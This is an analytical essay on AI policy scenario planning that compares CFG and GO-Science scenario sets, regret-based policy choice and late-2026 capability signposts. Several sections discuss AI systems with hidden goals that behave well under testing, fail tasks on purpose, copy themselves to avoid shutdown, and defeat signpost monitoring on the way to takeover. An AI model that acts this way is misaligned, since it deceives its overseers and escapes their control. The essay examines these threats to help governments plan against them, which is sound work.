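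**Open weights and misuse.** The team left out worlds where people can download powerful models and no disaster follows. It doesn't consider these worlds unlikely, but it wanted to keep the set small and thought policymakers could learn more from futures with misuse. However, the pair it lists for exclusion is open-weight models = 1, guardrails against misuse = 0. In its own table, 0 means that the guardrails are insufficient, so excluding this pair would remove the worlds with misuse and keep the others. The team almost certainly meant guardrails = 1, and the count is 210 either way.

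Correcting the digit doesn't fully solve the problem, because the guardrails parameter covers closed models and biological design tools but not models that anyone can download and alter. Closed models could be thoroughly safe while criminals freely misuse open ones. The box needs a separate parameter for the misuse of open models.

The choice makes the scenarios less useful to the people they are meant to help. A European health ministry, for example, might want to know whether to support a ban on releasing powerful open models. If every scenario containing such models also contains a catastrophe, the ban will look good in all of them, and the ministry will never consider a future in which the ban deprives its hospitals of cheap software they could run themselves. CFG's published set is better than its filter in this respect, because the ending *A Bright Winter* has widely available open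 models and no disaster, though these models may be too small to count as "powerful".

CFG excludes scenarios that combine an arms race with no automated AI research, calling it unrealistic for an arms race to develop before AI can accelerate its own development. But governments can race towards a capability they only expect. In CFG's own *Arms Race* scenario, a state-backed training run in 2027 produces a leap in research automation. That scenario passes the filter because both parameters are "yes" by the end. The filter removes the scenario in which rival governments spend the money and the leap never comes, which might be the most useful arms race for a finance ministry to consider.

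### Why the three grounds should stay apart

If CFG had removed only the combinations it considered inconsistent or implausible, 336 would have remained. Its other two exclusions removed 126 of these, more than a third, because they seemed less useful to its intended readers.

Combinations excluded for different reasons need different treatment later. Contradictory ones can stay out. Implausible ones should be dated, like any empirical exclusion, and *Take-Off* shows how soon they may need a second look. Irrelevant ones should stay in the box, on a separate list where a competition regulator or a hospital trust with a different question can find them. CFG concedes that judgements of plausibility and relevance vary with the person making them, and says it relied on internal debate and outside experts to catch its blind spots. But an expert reading finished drafts will find it much harder to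 notice one of the 302 missing combinations than to object to what is there.

### From 210 combinations to ten endings

The four exclusions shrank the box by a factor of about 2.4. The next step, from 210 to roughly ten archetypes, shrank it by a factor of 21 and relied entirely on judgement. The team asked which states of the world it must include and whether changing a single parameter would alter a story's implications for policy. If not, it folded the variant into another scenario. It had no fixed target but thought more than about ten scenarios would overwhelm readers.

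For rivalry between the United States and China, for example, the team defined a typical case: automated research, a narrow American lead and no treaty. That description fits 24 of the 210 combinations, and a method for aligning the systems exists in only half of them. CFG lists alignment among the differences it considered merging. But an arms race whose winner controls its AI is a very different story from one whose winner doesn't, and in the finished set *Loss of Control* is an ending of *Take-off*, not of *Arms Race*. GO-Science put the race and the misaligned system into the same scenario.

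Some of the ten stories had the same opening years, so the team joined them until the event that separates them. This gave five scenarios with two endings each:

| Scenario | Endings |
|---|---|
| Plateau | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem |
| Big AI | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail |
| Diplomacy | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause |
| Arms Race | Hot War; Multipolar World |
| Take-off | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control |

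The pairing improves on a list of ten because it shows where the paths divide. The two *Take-off* endings, for instance, have the same scores for AI's ability to do AI research from 2029 onwards, so readers can't use that measure to tell which one the world is in. They differ in the growth of computing power. In *Loss of Control*, that growth accelerates in 2031 and 2032 because the AI systems are trying to consolidate their power.

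Some of the endings did not come from the morphological box. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but its experts persuaded it that a long, polarised stand-off was just as relevant, so it wrote both endings. It also changed an ending of *Take-off* because strong open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba were a sign that the American lead might narrow. Around 20 experts commented, and CFG excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation to avoid commercial influence.

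Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Hamish Hobbs both contributed to CFG's scenarios and later advised GO-Science on its 2026 set. CFG also cites the UK government's 2023 scenarios in support of its choice of method. Both teams arrive at a slow world, a concentrated one and a misaligned take-off, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the teams had no connection.

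### What the larger boxes gained

A two-by-two matrix of capability and access would have put *AI Disrupts the Workforce* and *Knife's Edge* in the same cell, because both have capable AI controlled by a few companies. In *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, fairly narrow systems that work as expected put people out of work, while in *Knife's Edge* a general system may be deceiving the people testing it. A government would need different departments to handle each. GO-Science's extra uncertainties separated the two scenarios, and its scores let outsiders see what later editions dropped.

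CFG gained treaty and alignment parameters that would not fit in a matrix of speed and concentration, but then presented the results on just those two axes. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) concede in *Advanced AI* that the axes are not precisely defined and that each scenario's position is approximate. That is fine for a map, but this one omits whether alignment succeeded. The more lasting gain is that CFG published its definitions and exclusions. Readers can see the faults described above only because the team wrote down its reasons, whereas nobody outside GO-Science can examine the 19 combinations it eliminated.

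Neither team used its box to check coverage, which is what a box does best. If a score of 4 or 5 counts as high and 1 or 2 as low, the five scenarios of 2023 include 24 of the 40 possible pairs of extremes, and those of 2026 include 23 on the same five uncertainties. Both sets cover far more than the four pairs a matrix guarantees, but both leave large gaps. Half of the 16 missing pairs in 2023 involve high cooperation, and 11 of the 17 in 2026 involve low use, high cooperation or both.

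One extra scenario would have been enough to close these gaps. In a set of six, one scenario could set every uncertainty low, and each uncertainty could be high in exactly three of the other five, with no two uncertainties high in the same three. Any two uncertainties would then both be low in the first scenario. They would both be high in at least one of the others, because two sets of three scenarios chosen from five must overlap. Since the two sets differ, each uncertainty would also be high in some scenario where the other is low. There are ten ways to choose three scenarios from five, so six scenarios can show every pair of extremes for up to ten uncertainties. That is enough for GO-Science's six and CFG's nine, and the set would include a scenario with capable but little-used AI whether or not anyone voted for it.

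The number could rise once a panel has removed the pairs that really are impossible, because the remaining scenarios have to avoid them. Some of the six would also be hard to write, and if nobody can write a convincing story for a scenario, that is a reason to re-examine the pair it contains. CFG's ten endings leave ample room for such a design. The method note does not give the nine values for each finished scenario, so readers cannot check whether the endings already achieve it. It starts to list the values only for the arms race, where it prints "parameters = …".

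## Testing strategies against the scenarios and watching events

GO-Science recommends three exercises for planners who want to test their options against a finished set of scenarios. In *stress testing*, officials take a policy through every scenario and note where it works, where it fails and who gains or loses. In *backcasting*, they describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In the third exercise, they introduce a shock, for example by supposing that agreed safety checks fail because nobody can evaluate a general system across all its uses.

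Britain's Department of Health and Social Care stress-tested its plans against only three of the five 2026 scenarios. It assumed AI would be highly capable, reasoning that a health service has to decide how to use the technology whether or not it wants to, and left out the two scenarios in which AI progresses slowly. This saved work, but those were the scenarios in which an expensive AI programme might disappoint.

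### Three policies in three futures

The ministry deciding on a testing laboratory can do the same exercise with numbers. Suppose it compares leaving tests to the developers, funding the laboratory, and requiring a licence before anyone releases a powerful system. It scores each policy from 0 (disastrous) to 10 (excellent) in three futures: slow AI progress, fast progress where developers control their systems, and fast progress where the leading systems have hidden goals. The scores are invented.

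| Policy | Slow | Fast, controlled | Fast, hidden goals | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave tests to developers | 10 | 9 | 0 | 6.3 | 7 |
| Fund the laboratory | 8 | 7 | 3 | 6.0 | 4 |
| Require a licence | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5.0 | 6 |

A policy's *regret* in a scenario is how far its score falls below the best score any listed policy gets there. The laboratory's regrets are 10 − 8 = 2, 9 − 7 = 2 and 7 − 3 = 4, so its largest regret is 4.

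The usual decision rules lead to different choices. Leaving tests to developers has the best average score, the laboratory has the smallest maximum regret, and the licence has the highest worst-case score. A *robust* policy gives acceptable results in every scenario, so the ministry has to set a minimum acceptable score. If the minimum is 3, the laboratory and the licence both qualify, but only the licence qualifies if it is 4.

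The average depends on how the analyst divides the future into scenarios. If the analyst splits the hidden-goals scenario into a sudden takeover and a gradual one, both with the original scores, the licence moves from the worst average to the best, although nothing about the world has changed. A policy's largest regret doesn't change when a scenario is listed twice, but it does depend on which other policies are on the list. If someone adds a ban on all powerful AI, scoring 0, 0 and 10, none of the three rules would select it, but it raises the laboratory's largest regret to 7, which leaves the licence with the smallest maximum regret, at 6.

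The scoring scale can matter more than the decision rule. Because nobody can undo a takeover, the ministry might double every score in the hidden-goals column. The licence would then have both the best average and the smallest maximum regret. Officials should therefore agree on how bad they think the worst scenario is before they debate decision rules.

### Waiting for a signpost

The ministry can also adopt an *adaptive* plan, in which it funds the laboratory now and passes a licensing law that takes effect only if a signpost appears. Suppose a late licence scores 6 in the hidden-goals future, one point less than an early one. If the signpost appears only in that future, the plan scores 8, 7 and 6 across the three futures. Its average of 7 and largest regret of 2 are both better than any fixed policy achieves.

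Real signposts are less dependable. Let *d* be the chance that the signpost appears in the hidden-goals future, and *a* the chance of a false alarm in the fast, controlled future, where an unnecessary licence lowers the score by three points. The plan's average score is then 6 + *d* − *a*, which beats leaving tests to developers only if *d* − *a* is greater than 1/3.

### Anthropic's three cases

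Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, planned across scenarios in this way in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It varied one parameter, the difficulty of making advanced AI safe, and described what it would do in each case:

| Case | What it assumes | Anthropic's role |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses and help with misuse and social disruption |
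| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but enough research can prevent it | Find safe training methods and spread them |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control systems much more capable than people | Gather the evidence and sound the alarm |

Anthropic concentrated on the intermediate case because it thought safety research would make the most difference there. Unlike the rules above, this approach ranks scenarios by how much the planner's own effort can change the result, which is a sensible way to divide a research budget.

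It is a weaker guide to whether to build the systems at all, since Anthropic concluded that in the pessimistic case nobody should. Anthropic planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if they met safety standards. This adaptive plan works only if the company recognises the pessimistic case in time, and Anthropic warned that a pessimistic world might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

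The alarm also has to come early enough for governments to act on it, and a single parameter can't show whether it would. Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis therefore crosses Anthropic's three cases with three timelines from the economist Anton Korinek: AGI in about five years, AGI in about 20 years, and business as usual. In the pessimistic case, institutions would have time to respond to an alarm if AGI were 20 years away, but might have almost none if it were five years away. A planner who ranked the timelines separately from the difficulty would miss this difference.

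### Competition law, one variable at a time

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, who assessed European Union competition law one variable at a time instead of reading 486 combinations, summarise their findings in Verfassungsblog's *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022):

- **Capability.** Enforcement weakens as AI improves, because a firm could use it to conceal a cartel.
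- **Speed.** It weakens when progress is fast, because a fine that comes years later can't bring back competitors who have left the market.
- **Key input.** It is stronger if computing power is the bottleneck, since regulators can measure and redistribute hardware more easily than talent or data.
- **Architecture.** It is stronger if AI consists of many separate services, which regulators can monitor and split into independent companies.
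- **Number of developers.** It is stronger against a single dominant firm, whose market power is easier to prove.
- **Type of developer.** It is weaker against a state, or a company that can claim a state's immunity.

The last two findings interact. In GO-Science's *Take-Off*, the leading American companies have joined a partnership with the US government. If that partnership is immune, regulators never reach the stage of proving its market power, so having one dominant developer doesn't make this future easier to police. An analyst who takes one variable at a time would miss this, because they would count the developer's dominance as making policing easier and its state backing as making it harder.

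Hua and Belfield conclude that enforcement stays strong in many scenarios, but they show this only for one variable at a time. They could also have checked whether the effects of any two variables cancel each other. This would not have required reading all 486 combinations, because the five variables that produce them have 3, 3, 3, 3 and 6 values, which makes only 126 pairs of values from different variables.

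Experts in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a structured consultation on European AI policy, also thought that the EU's influence depends on vigorously enforcing existing law, including competition law. Some were willing to regulate access to computing infrastructure, which Hua and Belfield consider the easiest input to control.

### Theories of victory

Stress testing shows how a plan might fail, but planners also need an account of success. A *theory of victory* describes how humanity could avoid an existential catastrophe from AI. Katzke suggests that such theories may be more useful for judging strategies than lists of threats, because it is easier to design a plan to reach one outcome than to avoid many. They also serve as end points for backcasting.

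Katzke lists six scenarios from Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues in which advanced AI goes well. Alignment might prove easy, or the first transformative system might be aligned by luck. Many partial safeguards might together be enough. An accident might lead to strict regulation, as it did with nuclear power. The United States and China might cooperate. A government project might gain such a clear lead that it could proceed carefully.

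These theories depend on different scenarios, and pursuing some makes others harder to achieve. A government can do little to bring about luck or easy alignment. A national project needs a long lead, and trying to gain one could provoke the rivalry that prevents cooperation with China. Regulation after an accident requires an accident that people survive and understand, and a system with hidden goals would try to avoid causing one. Katzke thinks strong international regulation is worth pursuing in many scenarios, so a ministry could start with that.

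Katzke also asks that a theory be sustainable, meaning that the risk keeps falling. A constant 1 percent annual chance of catastrophe becomes a chance of about 63 percent over a century. If the annual risk started at 1 percent and halved every decade, the cumulative chance would never exceed about 18 percent. A treaty that only held the risk steady would therefore need a successor.

### Thresholds against the evidence of late 2026

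GO-Science tells officials to ask how they would know which future they are moving towards and what they would need to measure. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) helps with this by giving numbers for many of its parameters. The table compares some of these parameters, and GO-Science's capability trajectories for 2030, with the situation in late 2026.

| Parameter | Threshold | Late 2026 | Status |
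|---|---|---|---|
| Useful agents (CFG) | Reliable at office tasks of more than five steps | Long tasks are feasible, reliability varies | Nearly settled |
| Narrow US lead (CFG) | Less than one year ahead of China | Months, for released models | Settled for released models |
| Automated AI research (CFG) | AI can speed up all AI research threefold | Perhaps 1.7 times at one company | In doubt |
| Powerful open-weight models (CFG) | Public model trained with over 10²⁷ operations | Few developers publish the figure | In doubt |
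| Slowest trajectory (GO-Science) | Checkable tasks that take experts days | Reached at 50 percent success | Largely overtaken |
| Middle trajectory (GO-Science) | Checkable tasks that take a month or longer | Not reached | Open |
| Scalable alignment (CFG) | A known, robust method | No such method | Open |

Planners can drop scenarios that contradict an established "yes" sooner than those that contradict a "no". A "yes" on automated research or alignment would be hard to reverse, but a "no" that is still open can become a "yes" at any time.

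**Automated AI research.** METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that scores on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Attributing 80 percent of the extra 0.9 to AI gives a speed-up of about 1.7, well short of CFG's threefold threshold.

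The true gap may be smaller, because the comparison period began in March 2024, when AI was already helping researchers somewhat, and because CFG includes what AI could do even if nobody deploys it. But the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and it covers well-specified tasks, which are only part of research. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

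GO-Science expects that full automation will require AI systems to master work that is hard to check. Systems are still weaker at such work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

A planner should also watch for diminishing returns, which separate GO-Science's middle trajectory from its fastest. In the middle one, AI automates much of AI research, but shortages of computing power and data hold progress back. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's findings as showing no such bottleneck so far.

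*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. GO-Science reports a rise from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling about every three months, but elsewhere it gives a doubling time of about seven months. If the faster rate continues, an official relying on the slower one would expect models to reach each later threshold later than they do.

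*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder, checkable tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, which matches GO-Science's slowest trajectory for 2030. In both of GO-Science's slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, so they can now hold only if progress slows earlier or if there is a wide gap between passing half of such tasks and doing them dependably. If the 3.6-month trend continues, models will reach a working month of about 170 hours around September 2027. Even with a seven-month doubling time, they would get there by mid-2028.

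The February and November figures don't form a single trend. Twelve hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months, would have become about 68 hours by November, so the change of tasks probably accounts for much of the difference. The February estimate was also very uncertain. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives its 95 percent interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few very long tasks and the best models were close to the limit of what it could measure.

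In January, Cotra forecast that the horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The November figure is close to her original forecast, although it was measured on different tasks. A ministry with a 40-hour trigger could have acted in March or still been waiting in November, depending on which test and which end of the interval it used.

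**Open-weight models and the American lead.** CFG assumed that the largest training run of 2024 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations and that this figure would grow 2.5 to 3.5 times a year. If so, the largest run passed 10²⁷ in 2025, but this doesn't show that anyone has published the weights of a model that large. The threshold has also become less useful because developers keep getting more from the same computing power. GO-Science offers a better signpost, which is how long it takes an open-weight model to match the best closed one. It estimates this delay at about three months, against 18 months in its *Transformation Economy* scenario.

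Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, so a three-month delay also implies an American lead of well under a year among released models. The lead among unreleased systems is harder to judge. If one company's research really has doubled in speed, a six-month lead now represents as much progress as a one-year lead did before, and CFG's one-year threshold represents more progress than it did in 2025.

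People can disagree about when a developer has reached a signpost, such as Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. An adaptive plan should name in advance the measure, the person who will read it and the date of the next review. Otherwise, the argument over whether the signpost has appeared will use up the warning time.

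### When the system can hide the signposts

Checks like these rely on the assumption that what is being watched does not change its behavior in response. A system with hidden goals would have a reason to behave well under testing and to make its failures look like ordinary faults, as the system in *Take-Off* does. How much a year without warning signs should reassure officials then depends on how well such a system could hide.

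Suppose officials think there is a 20 percent chance that a leading system has hidden goals, and that a harmless system has a 10 percent chance of causing an alarming incident in any given year. If a system with hidden goals has an 80 percent chance of causing one, a year without an incident lowers the officials' estimate from 20 percent to about 5 percent. If such a system conceals its goals well and has only a 20 percent chance, the estimate falls only to about 18 percent. If it is so careful that it has a 5 percent chance, lower than a harmless system's, a year without an incident should raise the estimate slightly, to about 21 percent.

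The same figures determine whether the ministry's adaptive plan is worthwhile. With the clumsy system, *d* − *a* is 0.7, well above the required one third. With the careful concealer it is 0.1, so on average the ministry would do as well or better with a fixed policy.

Some signposts don't depend on a system's honesty. A ministry can track how much of a laboratory's research AI does, how much computing power it uses, and how many decisions people have handed over to it. These measures indicate how much damage a system with bad goals could do, but they rise in the controlled future too, as in CFG's two *Take-off* endings.

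A trigger based on such measures would therefore impose the licence in both fast futures but not in the slow one. It would score 8, 4 and 6, with an average of 6 and a largest regret of 5. It does better than an immediate licence on both counts, but no better than the laboratory alone. If the ministry counts the hidden-goals column double, the trigger has a higher average and a smaller largest regret than any of the three fixed policies. The case for it therefore depends on how much worse a takeover is than an unnecessary licence.

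In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, so its accuracy depends partly on the honesty of the systems being measured. Time horizons have a similar weakness, because a system could fail tasks on purpose. People should rate a sample of the work themselves and compare the result with records of computing use.

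Outsiders also depend on the developer for evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. But a ministry that ties a licensing law to the pace of automated research would rely on records it cannot read, so the law should give its inspectors access to them before the trigger is due.

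## Whether scenario exercises improve judgement

Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016) write in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* that there is almost no evidence of how scenario planning affects executives' judgement, and that the few existing experiments conflict. A ministry therefore can't assume that testing its plans against scenarios has made its officials better at judging the future. Psychologists know more about the narrower question of how a detailed story affects its readers.

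### Why detail persuades

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, ran one experiment on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. The other estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high, although every future with both events is also a future with the suspension. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. Two other questions, one of them put to 245 students, gave similar results:

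| Outcome in 1983 | Estimate for the outcome alone | Added cause | Estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet suspension of relations (forecasters) | 0.14% | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| 30 percent fall in US oil consumption (forecasters) | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| Flood drowning over 1,000 people in North America (students) | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

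Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The first group of forecasters may not have thought of Poland. If so, the story corrected a failure of imagination, which is what scenario planners hope stories will do.

That explanation fails when the same person sees both statements. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, and asked which was more probable: that he had suffered a heart attack, or that he had suffered one and was over 55. The second statement was chosen by 58 percent. When the researchers gave the age to an unrelated Mr G. instead, the figure fell to 29 percent. Both versions contained the same number of details, so the causal link between age and heart attacks accounts for much of the error.

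Adding a motive has a similar effect. Among students who read that a businessman under investigation might have "killed one of his employees", 23 percent ranked this as likelier than his being a drug addict. Among those who read that he had done it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50 percent did. Readers of AI scenarios could make the same mistake. "The system copies itself to an outside server because its developer plans to shut it down" sounds more believable than "the system copies itself to an outside server", but it is less probable because it excludes copying for any other reason.

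The wording of the question strongly affects people's judgements. When Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages, 65 percent of respondents wrongly gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25 percent made the error. That share fell to 11 percent when respondents first had to say how many of the 100 were over 55. Gerd Gigerenzer, whose dispute with Tversky and Kahneman is the subject of Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, argues that many such biases disappear when people work with frequencies. Most of the bias disappeared in this experiment, so asking for counts instead of percentages is an easy precaution for planners.

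People also notice obvious contradictions. Respondents judged "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" less probable than either half. This is encouraging for cross-consistency assessment, which relies on people spotting pairs that clash. But the configurations that survive are coherent, and coherence makes a story seem likelier than it is. A panel that has just removed contradictions should be especially careful not to treat the remaining futures as probable.

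### Experiments with whole scenarios

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the results of scenario exercises with political experts. When the experts divided broad possibilities into more specific ones, their probabilities added up to more than one. The experts most open to competing ideas were also the most affected, apparently because they found every story somewhat plausible. The same could happen to a panel that puts the chance of AI takeover at 20 percent and then considers the seven takeover stories one by one. If it gives each one 5 percent, its total rises to 35 percent, though it has learned nothing new about AI.

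Other researchers found benefits. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that working with scenarios could lead people to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which helps if they started out overconfident. In an experiment published in 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss.

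The evidence closest to a ministry's situation comes from three field experiments reported in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). The experts judged investments in transport infrastructure, much of which lasts for decades, and their organisations planned to use the results. Two to six days before the workshop, and before seeing any of the four scenarios, each participant judged whether to invest in each item.

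Contrary to the earlier experiments, Phadnis and colleagues found that the scenarios made the experts neither more nor less confident overall. The experts favoured an investment more if it proved useful in the scenario they had used, and less if it did not.

Changing one's view of an investment is reasonable when a scenario reveals something new about it, but this also gives a lot of influence to whoever picks the scenarios. Britain's health department tested its plans against only the three 2026 scenarios with highly capable AI, so its officials probably came away keener on AI programmes than they would have been after considering all five.

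None of these experiments measured whether people's judgements about the future became more accurate. Wider ranges are an improvement only if the old ones were too narrow, and a changed opinion of a railway might be a worse one. Participants' own reports are a poor substitute for measuring accuracy, because people could be wrong about how much an enjoyable workshop helped them. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR trial in which experienced programmers believed that early-2025 AI tools had made them 20 percent faster, when the tools had made them 19 percent slower.

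### When multiplying the steps misleads

The usual way to counter a persuasive story is to multiply the probabilities of its steps, so that ten steps at 90 percent each come to about 35 percent. This is correct if the steps are independent, or if each 90 percent is the chance of a step *given that all the earlier ones have happened*, however strongly the steps are linked.

Critics often judge the probability of each step in a scenario separately and then multiply the results. If a scenario has ten steps that are each 90 percent likely, the true chance that all of them happen could be anywhere from 0 to 90 percent. It is 90 percent if the steps all succeed or fail together, and 0 if exactly one of the ten always fails.

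A shared cause pushes the figure up. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that present AI methods keep improving with more computing power. If they do, each step in the story has a 98 percent chance, and if they don't, each has 58 percent. Every step then still has a 90 percent chance overall (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58), but the chance of all ten is

0.8 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.58¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

which is nearly double the naive figure.

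The other problem is that many routes may lead to a story's ending. If one detailed route to AI takeover has a 5 percent chance and there are twelve independent routes of that size, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. Refuting one route would lower that chance only to about 43 percent.

Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios mislead people about plans that depend on many steps. Success through a series of likely steps makes a good story, whereas failure can happen in many ways, each too unlikely to merit its own story. If a developer's safety plan has ten parts that must all work, each independently 90 percent reliable, people will find it easy to imagine the plan succeeding, though it is nearly twice as likely to fail.

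### AI 2027 as a single path

The debate over AI 2027, which describes a single detailed path, confuses the probability of that path with the probability of its outcome. Sarma and colleagues call the scenario the most detailed public statement of the view that scaling up present methods will produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Multiplying the probabilities of its steps shows that events are very unlikely to follow the whole path. This is much weaker evidence about whether AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027, because that could happen without most of the scenario's other events.

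The authors' forecasts have moved independently of the story, first later and then earlier. Sarma and colleagues thought Kokotajlo's shift from 2027 to 2030 was healthy and that the three-year difference mattered little in practice. But for a ministry that needs three years to build a testing laboratory, that difference determines whether the laboratory opens in time.

The group's November 2026 update moved the likely arrival of AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to 2027. Before that, even the author with the earliest forecast had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

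Writing a vivid scenario evidently didn't stop the forecasters from changing their minds twice. Their readers are more at risk of *anchoring*, because the title stayed the same while the forecasts changed. Anchoring means treating a first estimate as the base for all later ones. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn that planners who rely on a single scenario are more likely to anchor on it.

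Their suggested safeguard has aged badly, though. They advised planners to keep scenarios close to the present and not to assume machine-learning methods that did not yet exist or an imminent "singularity" (runaway technological progress). In February 2026 OpenAI described a new model as instrumental in creating itself. A planner who followed this advice in 2020 would probably have ruled out a scenario with such a model.

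The detail in AI 2027 is also useful. Tversky and Kahneman note that a forecast of 6 to 9 percent inflation can be more useful than one of 3 to 12 percent, even though it is more likely to be wrong, because it tells people more. A dated path gives readers many chances to find where it is wrong. As steps come true, completing the whole path also becomes more probable. If each of ten steps has a 90 percent chance given those before it, the chance of completing the path rises from 35 percent at the start to 66 percent once six steps have happened.

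### What a box prevents, and what it costs

Tversky and Kahneman describe how to make the conjunction fallacy impossible by breaking every event down into elementary possibilities that can't occur together and adding up their probabilities. They thought this impractical for most doctors, judges and political analysts. A morphological box with mutually exclusive values is such a breakdown.

The takeover box has 44 configurations after the consistency check. Officials could imagine 1,000 futures that end in takeover and divide them among the 44. They would then add up four configurations to get the number of futures in which people lose control gradually. All four have incremental progress, so this number could not exceed the number with incremental progress. The total could not exceed 1,000, so the inflation that Tetlock found could not occur. The method also uses the frequency format that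 cut errors in the heart-attack experiment.

A two-by-two matrix gives the same protection with four numbers if its cells cover every future, but a single path gives none because the 1,000 is not divided among alternative futures.

The box can also distort judgement because people with no strong opinion tend to spread probability evenly over whatever categories they see. An even split would put gradual loss of control at 4/44, or 9 percent, and a sudden jump at 24/44, or 55 percent, but those figures come from how many values the analysts listed. Officials can reduce the effect by dividing the 1,000 futures by one parameter at a time, starting with the one they understand best. They can then repeat the exercise in a different order and compare the results.

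The box also lacks the sequence of events that makes AI 2027 effective. Without one, a reader can't see why a government that had been warned would still hand over control, and ministers are unlikely to remember a numbered configuration. Planners therefore end up writing stories anyway, and Montgomery and Nelson observe that decision-makers given several scenarios often anchor on one of them. Showing officials the numbers for the whole box before they read any story would at least give them something to compare the story with.

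### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

GO-Science and the Centre for Future Generations both published their scenarios without probabilities. Montgomery and Nelson argue for this approach, which they call *possibilistic* thinking. Planners using it concentrate on how serious an event would be because nobody can calculate its odds. Officials often round small probabilities down to zero. Before the 11 September 2001 attacks, the FBI and the Federal Aviation Administration failed to act on warnings about aircraft as weapons because they considered the plot highly unlikely.

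They also describe the opposite danger, that a frightening scenario can lead people to ignore probability. They cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher, who points out that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States. Such an attack was very unlikely, but planning for it put weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made accidental war more likely. A government that prepared only for a sudden AI takeover could make a similar mistake, for example by giving one agency a secret monopoly on powerful systems.

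Sarma and colleagues also want planners to act without precise probabilities. But they concede that the standard argument for preparing early, that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much, can justify almost any amount of precaution. Planners therefore need some judgement of likelihood to set a limit.

Scenarios without numerical probabilities still include judgements about likelihood. In its first set of scenarios, GO-Science described self-improvement leading to superintelligence as possible by 2030 but not likely. Nobody can score that forecast, because one reader could take "not likely" to mean 5 percent and another 40 percent.

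A ministry can often manage without a precise figure by finding the probability at which its choice would change. Take the invented scores for its three policies under slow progress, fast progress with control, and fast progress with hidden goals. The policy with the best average depends on the chance of hidden goals as follows:

| Weight on the hidden-goals scores | Leave tests to developers | Fund the laboratory | Require a licence |
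|---|---|---|---|
| As scored | Below 40% | From 40% to between 43% and 50% | Above that |
| Ten times as much | Below 6% | From 6% to between 7% and 9% | Above that |

The upper limit for the laboratory varies with how the remaining probability divides between the slow future and the controlled one. Officials who all put the chance of hidden goals somewhere between 10 and 30 percent would agree on developer testing under the first row and on a licence under the second. Debating the probability within that range would not change their decision, which depends on how much worse a takeover is than its score on their scale.

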